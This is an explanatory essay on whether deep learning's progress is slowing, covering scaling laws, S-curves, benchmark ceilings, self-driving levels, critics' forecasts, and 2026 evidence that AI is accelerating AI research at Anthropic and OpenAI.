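# Is deep learning's progress flattening, and what would a slowdown mean for self-driving cars and other safety-critical AI?

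## What it means for a progress curve to flatten

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Nearly all current AI uses it, including chatbots, coding agents, programs that read medical scans and the software that drives robotaxis. Since at least 2018, critics have argued that its gains are running out, often citing self-driving cars as evidence. Other researchers see progress continuing or speeding up. Still others hold that average ability matters less on the road than how often a system fails in rare situations. People in this debate are often talking about different progress curves.

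A neural network is in effect a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, start out random. Training repeatedly runs examples through the formula, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues contrast this with older expert systems, in which specialists chose in advance which features of, say, an X-ray to examine. A deep network starts with a far larger pool of candidate features, and training determines which ones matter. This flexibility lets one method serve many fields, but it requires a great deal of computation. The image classifier Noisy Student, for example, had 480 million parameters to set from only 1.2 million labelled pictures.

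Developers of language models use that computation at several stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers track progress by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, they reward the model for good results on tasks, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer questions, for example by reasoning at length before it replies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL helps mostly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, which requires more inference compute for every question.

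### Inputs, years and failures

A progress curve can show how much a system improves with each added unit of compute, data or money, or how much it improves over time. It can also show the failure rate in a particular use, such as crashes per million miles for one company's cars in one city. A headline about AI "slowing down" could refer to any of these curves, and they can move in opposite directions.

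The return on inputs is the best measured. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a smooth power law. A scaling law of this kind is a fitted formula, and for compute it reads:

L(C) = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, a is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary, and b is the exponent that sets how quickly loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.05, if developers divide the compute well between a bigger model and more training. Doubling the compute then cuts the loss by roughly 3.4% (2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966), and a tenfold increase cuts it by roughly 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891). Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*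 (2025) points out.

Suppose a training run with one unit of compute ends with a loss of 3.00. Ten units bring the loss to 2.67, a hundred to 2.38 and a thousand to 2.12. Going from one unit to ten adds nine units and lowers the loss by 0.33. Going from a hundred to a thousand adds nine hundred units and lowers the loss by 0.26, which is less than a hundredth as much per added unit.

A scaling law implies diminishing returns from its first point, since each further unit of resources reduces loss by less than the one before. Diminishing returns observed in 2026 would therefore be consistent with what the formula already implied in 2020. A plateau, by contrast, is a period in which ability barely improves with time, whatever developers spend. Evidence for a plateau would have to show a departure from the law, with loss stuck above the line that earlier runs followed. Kaplan and colleagues saw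 no such departure at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the trend must flatten out before loss reaches zero.

Later versions of the formula build that flattening in. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a floor, below which no amount of compute brings the loss:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

Only the excess above the floor L∞ shrinks by a fixed percentage, so total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the simple formula predicts, and that percentage shrinks as loss nears the floor. The slope also differs between experimental regimes, so the law describes the range researchers have measured, and extrapolating beyond it is risky. The exponent b varies by task. In image recognition, Thompson and colleagues found that halving the error rate took more than 500 times the compute, which corresponds to a b of about 0.11.

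It is harder to say how much a given cut in loss is worth to a user, because the scaling law doesn't measure that. Forethought estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With b at 0.05, a seventyfold increase in compute cuts loss by only 19%, but each new model was plainly better than the last. A system's economic value could rise much faster than its loss falls, or more slowly.

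### How yearly progress can rise while returns fall

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. With b at 0.05, that growth cuts loss by about 7.7% a year for as long as it continues. If compute had only doubled each year, loss would have fallen by 3.4% a year. Moving from doubling to quintupling would therefore more than double yearly progress, even though each additional unit of compute would reduce loss by less than the one before.

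If budgets, chips or electricity stopped growing, yearly progress from added compute would stop too, even though the scaling law still held. A slowdown can therefore happen because more compute no longer improves a method's results or because developers can no longer get more of it, and the two causes have different remedies.

A new training technique may reach the old level of ability with half the compute, which is equivalent to doubling the hardware. Researchers therefore multiply actual training compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result "effective compute", as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Forethought used earlier estimates of fourfold annual growth in compute and threefold annual gains in efficiency to calculate that effective compute rises twelvefold each year. It also pointed out that efficiency gains lower the constant in the formula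 but don't change the exponent. The next halving of loss therefore still takes a million times as much compute as the last.

New stages of training can also shift yearly progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's measure of a model's ability, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the figure for models without that kind of reasoning is 6. On this index, yearly progress sped up while the returns to pretraining compute kept diminishing as before.

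### S-curves

An exponential rise may continue, or it may turn out to have been the lower half of an S-curve (also called a sigmoid), in which growth accelerates, passes an inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, where a quantity y grows over time according to

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/M)

with k the initial growth rate and M the ceiling. When y is 1% of M, the bracket equals 0.99 and the growth is exponential for all practical purposes. When y reaches half of M the bracket has fallen to 0.5, and this is the inflection point. Data from the early stretch pin down k well and carry almost no information about M.

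*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a more extreme case, in which the braking term has no effect until y reaches half its ceiling. Curves with different ceilings are then identical at the start, so even infinitely many perfect early measurements could not distinguish them. Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while output kept rising. A July 2020 paper projected a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

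There is a similar dispute over AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR reported that this measure had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, five months before the newest model in their data. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a premature fit to put the inflection point there. Ge and colleagues grant that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. METR's series continued until May 2026, and its plot still showed an exponential increase, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

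Ge and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on that date. They treat a model's ability as the product of separate technologies, such as the base model and its trained reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps rising steeply until the last component passes its inflection point, and only then levels off. An apparent exponential may therefore be a product of S-curves. If so, its continuation depends on a new component arriving before the current one levels off, and past data cannot establish whether one will.

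### Tests that run out of room

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so its curve flattens as models master the benchmark, even if they keep improving steadily. If a model improves in equal steps, each tripling its odds of answering a typical question correctly, its score rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The gains shrink from 25 points to little more than 2, so on a chart progress would appear to have nearly stopped. But the failure rate falls from 50% to 25%, 10%, 3.6% and 1.2%, and each step removes a larger share of the remaining failures than the one before. The last few points may hardly matter for a chatbot, but they can determine whether a system that acts without supervision is reliable enough to sell or only to demonstrate.

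Researchers turned to time horizons partly to escape this ceiling, since tasks can always get longer. But the scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and estimated how hard each task was for the systems. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. So progress can be accelerating even when the chart shows a steady pace, and a sudden leap can be partly due to an easy stretch of the scale.

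### Assisting a driver and replacing one

A use is safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure someone, as in driving, surgery or flight control. The failure rate is what matters in these uses, and it depends on the operating domain as well as the quality of the model. A driving system's operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is approved to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most discussion of self-driving cars, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. An operator can lower its failure rate without changing the neural network by keeping its cars out of the snow, and the rate can rise when the cars enter a harder city, even if their software has just improved.

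The standard sorts driving features into six levels, according to who does what.

| Level | The system | The human | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes, at most | Drives | None |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road | Limited |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects | Limited |
| 3 | Drives | Takes over on request | Limited |
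| 4 | Drives, and reaches a safe stop unaided if it must | Rides | Limited |
| 5 | Drives, and reaches a safe stop unaided if it must | Rides | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

The important division is between levels 2 and 3. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes every level up to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor", and levels 4 and 5 as "System Drives, You Ride". With an attentive human at the wheel, a system's mistake leads to a crash only if the human also misses it. A system that needed correcting once every thousand miles could be a useful driver's aid, but it would not be safe to sleep in the car. Replacing the driver does not always remove people from the operation. Under SAE International's standard, a level 4 car can still count as driving itself when a remote worker helps it. In the standard's example, the car stops for an object in its lane until the worker, looking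 through the car's cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to drive on.

The levels also don't rank features by technical difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, and SAE International considers a level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather much harder to build. Manufacturers assign the level themselves based on what they designed the feature to do, so it doesn't indicate how often the feature fails.

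## The case that deep learning is running out of gains

Critics who expect deep learning to taper off usually argue that its gains have come mainly from scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more compute. They say each further gain costs more than the last, so developers will eventually be unable or unwilling to pay. They add that deep learning performs poorly in situations unlike its training data, and that scale alone does not fix this. They therefore expect progress to slow, first in uses such as driving, where unfamiliar situations keep arising and mistakes can kill. Critics have based forecasts on this argument since 2018, long enough to compare each claim with what happened.

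### Scale and its price

In May 2018 the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a widely read blog post, *AI winter is well on its way*, which drew on an OpenAI chart of the compute used to train well-known systems. He argued that vision networks had stopped improving much by the time they used a hundred times the compute of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. The largest systems on the chart, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute, but much of it went into simulating games to produce their own training data. He concluded that extra compute helps little without vastly more data, and that only simulated games could supply data on that scale.

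Part of this was a ceiling effect. Vision researchers measured progress on ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures in a thousand categories, and by 2018 the best networks had little room left to improve on it. The claim about data was wrong. A network can learn from unlabelled text by predicting each next word and checking the prediction against the actual word, and the internet held an enormous amount of text. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on such text. It had 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet, and could translate, summarize and answer questions after seeing a few examples.

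Piekniewski doubted that an AlexNet a thousand times bigger would be qualitatively better. He may have been right about AlexNet, but GPT-3 used a newer design, the transformer, and a new kind of data. Scale produced the gains only after researchers had found a design and data that made scaling effective. Future progress may depend on more such discoveries, as Ge and colleagues' model of stacked S-curves also implies.

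Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues put numbers on the rising cost in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. They began with a theoretical minimum. To cut a statistical model's error by a factor of k, developers need at least k² times as many training examples. Deep networks have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the data. Training compute depends on the two multiplied together:

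compute ∝ k² × k² = k⁴

Halving the error (k = 2) should therefore take at least 16 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues found an exponent of about nine in published image-recognition results, which gives their figure of more than 500 times (2⁹ = 512).

Safety-critical uses need much more than a halving of the error rate, so the same arithmetic implies far larger increases in compute. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine" of reliability, because it adds a nine to the success rate, as in going from 99% to 99.9%. One nine would require 10,000 times the compute at the theoretical minimum and a billion times at the observed rate. A car's failure rate need not follow ImageNet's curve, because a car sees each object many times and often through several kinds of sensor. But reaching high reliability only by enlarging a network would require increases in compute of this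 kind.

Thompson and colleagues also projected that if recent gains continued, the best systems would reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet by 2025. They estimated that training such a system would cost about $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to pay that. They wrote that researchers would either find more efficient methods or abandon the problem, and progress would languish.

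Nobody paid the projected cost of reaching 5% error on ImageNet. Google's CoCa model got the error down to 9% in 2022, by which time much of the field's effort had moved to language. The 5% target was also a poor one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, so even a flawless classifier would have missed the target. The projection was a useful warning about brute force, but it is weak evidence of a limit on machine vision.

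In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. A critic can accept this figure because it measures the cost of matching a result that some model has already achieved. Thompson and colleagues were writing about the cost of beating the best result, and developers still increase training compute about fivefold a year to do that. The second premise therefore still describes the frontier, but it doesn't establish when progress must stop, because cheaper methods let developers do more with any budget.

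### Outside the training data

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, gave the fullest account of the third premise. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten limits of the method. It needs too much data, and what it learns transfers poorly to slightly different tasks. It handles nested structure badly, struggles with inferences that go beyond the text, makes little use of existing knowledge and cannot inherently distinguish causes from correlations. It assumes a largely stable world. Its workings are opaque, its answers are often untrustworthy, and engineers find it hard to build on.

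He traced many of these problems to neural networks' failure to extrapolate to cases beyond their training examples. The networks interpolate, which means they handle new cases that fall between those examples.

An experiment Marcus ran in 1997 shows the difference. He trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, so that 12 should produce 12. The networks received numbers in binary, with one input node and one output node for each digit, and they trained only on even numbers. They handled even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110). Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the network to switch on its last output node. A person would have seen the rule at once. Adding nodes or layers made no difference.

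Newer networks had similar trouble. Marcus cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test. The average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. A vision system mistook real stop signs for speed limit signs after other teams lightly defaced them.

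Several of his judgments aged badly. He thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Any current chatbot can answer his examples. He also saw no advance towards open-ended inference in systems that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a film. Pretraining applies the same idea to text, and it led to that advance.

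Marcus's defenders can reply that the training data grew to cover the range of most questions people ask, so models can now interpolate where they once had to extrapolate. This is plausible, and it would explain why ability rose while the underlying weakness remained. But the same reply could explain away any success unless critics of deep learning specify in advance which problems lie outside the data. It is more persuasive for driving than for conversation, because a company can collect far more text about wheelchairs than film of unusual wheelchairs in traffic.

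The limits concerning trust and engineering have held up best. Marcus cited a talk in which the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou contrasted the field with aircraft design. Aircraft engineers build complex systems from simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantee, and a network can become much more capable without gaining one.

In March 2022 Marcus returned to the theme in a *Nautilus* essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that deep learning worked best where stakes were low and rough results were enough. Deep learning kept improving that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The success of a chatbot does little to settle his claim about stakes, because its users can tolerate mistakes that a passenger in a driverless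 car cannot.

### Driving as the test case

Piekniewski expected deep learning's weaknesses to show first in autonomous driving, where the technology had to work in the real world. He had three main pieces of evidence. California's records showed that Nvidia's test car could not drive ten miles without a disengagement, in which the automation hands control to the human or the human takes over. Tesla had not delivered the coast-to-coast autonomous drive it had promised, and its Autopilot could not yet recognize a traffic light. In March 2018, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software spent several seconds trying to classify what was in front of it.

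Piekniewski's explanation was that a camera delivers a huge amount of information, while the correct response is a small adjustment of the wheel or pedals. Each example therefore gives a network very little guidance about which features of the scene matter, and the network can easily learn accidental patterns. Humans start with a sense of space, speed and movement that evolved long before cars. Piekniewski proposed that machines should learn to predict both everything they perceive and the right action.

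The evidence was uneven. Autopilot was a driver's aid, as he acknowledged, so its failings were weak evidence about systems designed to replace the driver. Nvidia's result came from one small test programme. In the Uber case, the company had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, which was a design decision rather than a flaw in neural networks in general.

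That July, the journalist Russell Brandom brought the argument to a wider public in a Verge article titled *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock*. He reported growing concern among experts that reliable accident avoidance might be "years, if not decades" away, which could put full autonomy out of reach for a generation. Marcus argued that an image classifier trained on thousands of ocelots can recognize another one, but a classifier trained only on housecats and jaguars cannot infer that an ocelot is something in between. A self-driving system with the same weakness would need training data for nearly every scenario it might meet.

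*Autonomous cars and robots beating clothes on rocks* (2018), a blog post responding to Brandom, gives a more everyday example. The blogger was teaching a 16-year-old to drive and told her to slow down for a shopping district. She asked why just as she passed a man in a mouth-operated wheelchair, who was coming the wrong way between her car and the parked ones. A learner can understand why to drive slowly near shops without having seen many such wheelchairs.

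In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks largely agreed with Brandom's pessimism. He took particular interest in a passage about Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher associated with the start-up Drive.ai. Ng had suggested that people near driverless cars could learn to behave more predictably. That would make the technical problem easier, but the suggestion implies that the cars could not handle the streets as they were. Apple bought Drive.ai in 2019, as the start-up was preparing to close.

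The forecast in Brandom's article, "years, if not decades," did not distinguish between a driverless service in a limited area and a car that could drive anywhere a person can. It was too pessimistic about the limited service. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a taxi service with no human driver to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, little more than two years after the article. The forecast was reasonable for a car that could drive anywhere, which was still a long way off. The critics had good reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar situations, but they gave less weight to the possibility that a company could restrict where and under what conditions its cars drove until such situations became rare enough to manage.

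### Predicted winters

An AI winter is a period when confidence in the field collapses and funding dries up. Researchers usually count two. Marcus linked the first to a 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who found AI too brittle and narrow for practical use. The researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky correctly predicted the second. They warned at a 1984 conference that inflated expectations would bring on another winter, and it began about three years later, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that when she received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

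Their objections also have a long history. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's list to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey of the field in its first cycle. Dreyfus was criticizing programs built from hand-written rules, while Marcus recommended combining neural networks with descendants of that approach.

Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to date. As early signs, he noted that Ng's Twitter posts had fallen from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in the first months of 2018, that OpenAI had been rather quiet, and that journalists were reporting that Google did not know what to do with DeepMind. Signs like these were mostly noise. Over the next two years OpenAI produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in 2024 two DeepMind researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Because the forecast had no date, it can never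 strictly fail, but anyone who had acted on it in 2018 would have missed the largest investment boom in the field's history.

Marcus's version was conditional and easier to test. If driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or failed to reach full autonomy after many promises, he thought the whole field could face "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". That condition was met. Mitchell opens her paper with failed predictions for 2020, including one headline's figure of ten million self-driving cars on the road by that year and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million within a year. Money left the sector as Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. But the downturn didn't spread beyond self-driving, because language models gave investors another reason to fund deep learning.

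This failure mainly weakens the inference from technical limits to a general collapse. Whether an AI winter comes depends on how far results fall short of investors' expectations, so a boom can continue despite real technical weaknesses if some other application succeeds. Likewise, a sharp fall in AI funding would show that investors had expected too much too soon, but the scaling laws might still hold.

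Mitchell attributes the cycle to people understanding intelligence too poorly to judge how far away a goal is. She describes four fallacies. The first is treating success on a narrow task as a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. The second is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when perception and movement have often proved harder to automate than chess. The third is naming programs and benchmarks after human abilities such as "understanding", which misleads the researchers themselves. The fourth is assuming that intelligence can exist entirely apart from a body.

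Later events counted against the first point more than the second. Training on one narrow task, predicting text, produced systems with a very wide range of abilities. Yet those systems wrote good computer programs before any company could sell a car that drives itself everywhere. That order supports the critics' fourth step, that progress comes late to physical and dangerous work, but not their belief that deep learning as a whole was about to slow.

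### The argument in 2026

Some experts in the field now support a more cautious form of the argument. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI. It published its third report on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main findings. According to the first, scaling drove the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 but now faces data and compute constraints, which are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute".

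Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel of twelve, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, considers new high-quality data scarce and the compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects further gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms, but the panel finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns.

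This supports updated versions of the first two premises. Piekniewski described a data shortage in 2018, but he was mistaken about where data could come from. In 2026, developers face a more serious shortage because they have used so much of the good text that exists. The claim about expense is partly a judgment about returns. A developer can afford a frontier model that costs too much for the revenue it earns, and investors may keep covering the difference for years.

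The panel does not draw the critics' conclusion, however. Its last finding is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and that if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. Smith also reports that the panel counts mathematics and software development among the fields AI is already transforming, although many people had thought them beyond its reach. New mathematics is hard to reconcile with the view that networks only fill gaps between their training examples, since the proof of an open problem is not among those examples.

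Insiders have not forecast better than the critics either. Wooldridge gave a talk on the report at Stanford on 18 November. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announced the event, lists among its topics why the field's experts underestimated in 2021 how far scaling the transformer would go. An expert panel's view that scaling is short of data and money describes present constraints well, but past forecasts give little reason to trust anyone's estimate of how much those constraints will limit scaling by 2031.

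If the panel is right about the next phase, the gains may be uneven in a way that supports the critics' fourth step. A mathematician can let a model reason for hours, but a car approaching a pedestrian has a fraction of a second to respond, and its computer has to fit in the vehicle. Methods that improve results through longer reasoning therefore offer least when the car has to brake. They can still help a driving company before the car sets out, for instance in writing software or analysing crashes, and smaller models would help the car directly.

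## The case that progress continues or speeds up

Researchers who expect AI to keep improving usually accept that each method has diminishing returns. They argue that overall ability keeps rising because developers who have taken the easy gains from one method move money and compute to another that is still in its early, fast-improving stage. This matches Ge and colleagues' model of stacked S-curves, with the added expectation that new curves will keep arriving before the old ones flatten.

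In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems increasingly drive their own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He writes that OpenAI committed itself to scale around 2017, after several research projects had shown consistent returns to more compute. He regards the new algorithms since then largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". In mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that reason before they answer.

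### Where the gains come from

Larger pretraining runs are the oldest source of progress. To predict text better, a model has to capture more of what produced it, such as the rules of a programming language or the steps of a calculation. Pachocki reports that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they don't reason in words. Such gains would suit a car better than longer reasoning would, although progress in language models may not carry over to driving.

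Better algorithms are another source of progress, and the gains from separate improvements multiply. Three changes that each cut the compute needed by 20% together cut it by nearly half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But researchers need compute to find and test such changes, and Pachocki observes that algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and a program checks the results, perhaps by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, developers can keep improving it without finding more human text, which partly answers the critics' point about scarce data.

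RL also gave developers a temporary way to speed up progress. Suppose RL takes 1% of a compute budget that grows fivefold a year. A developer who raises that share to 10% multiplies RL compute by fifty in one year. Another tenfold increase in the share the next year would use up the whole budget, and RL compute could then grow no faster than the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, noted that time horizons for recent models were doubling about every three and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's original trend. One of the post's projections had the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026.

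Longer reasoning at inference lets a model work in steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. The simplest version is repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, and a checker reliably recognizes a correct answer, the chance of success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 10% chance of success, twenty independent tries have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer. The developer pays for all twenty, and the method fails if nobody can tell which answer is right. It also doesn't help a self-driving car at a junction, because the car gets only one try.

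The newest source of progress is AI that does part of the research, which could speed up all the others. OpenAI has published figures on its own use of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Huxiu's *OpenAI's chief scientist says deep learning research may see "avalanche-like" acceleration around 2027* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks these agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Yet humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that its Claude models can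 match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but are much worse at choosing goals.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It is hard to measure how much this help speeds up research. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made software developers 19% slower. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought the tools were probably speeding developers up more than they had a year earlier, but it had only very weak evidence of how much. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post from that spring, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times.

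Much better evidence came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how fast the models were improving instead of how fast people were working. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on pretraining, RL and training compute, but did not try the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

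Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of those versions fitted the data about equally well.

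METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

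Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind that finding. The public data make some acceleration likely, but accepting the doubling, and the share of it attributed to AI, requires much more trust in METR's judgment.

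### The feedback loop

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress is three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

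Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model that gives the two equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI adds only labour, doubling this rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, so they need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI speeds them up about twelve times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Both figures are far above the spring estimate of 1.6 times. That estimate covered only engineering and predates the newest models, but such a large gap is also a reason to suspect that the estimated doubling is too high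 or that AI caused less of it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether such a speed-up could feed on itself. In *Updates from METR report* (2026) he divides the feedback loop into three stages, with ability measured on the Epoch index:

higher ECI → more AI research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

In the first stage, better models do more and better research work. METR's findings led Davidson to think this link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index came with a very large increase in useful labour.

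He is less sure of the second stage, where extra labour has to produce extra research. Ten times as many ideas are of limited use if there aren't enough chips to test them. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps on its own. It doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales than anyone has yet trained, and extra labour couldn't uncover those.

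In the third stage, research effort produces better models. If some of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier than expected, each unit of effort yields more than Davidson had assumed, so he raises his estimate for this stage slightly.

The loop speeds up without outside help only if each gain returns from the third stage larger than it started. Suppose researchers raise a model's score by 10 points and each trip round the loop returns 60% of the previous gain. The next gains are 6 points, then 3.6, and the total never passes 25. If each trip returned 120%, every gain would be bigger than the last. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way", though he expects automated research to make progress much faster even if the gains then shrink.

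Two economists at METR (2026) who had co-written a paper on the loop reached a similar conclusion in July. They wrote that an acceleration could fizzle out for lack of data, experiments, or compute for training or inference, or because the models' skills were too specific to one kind of algorithm or to research itself. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these obstacles, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

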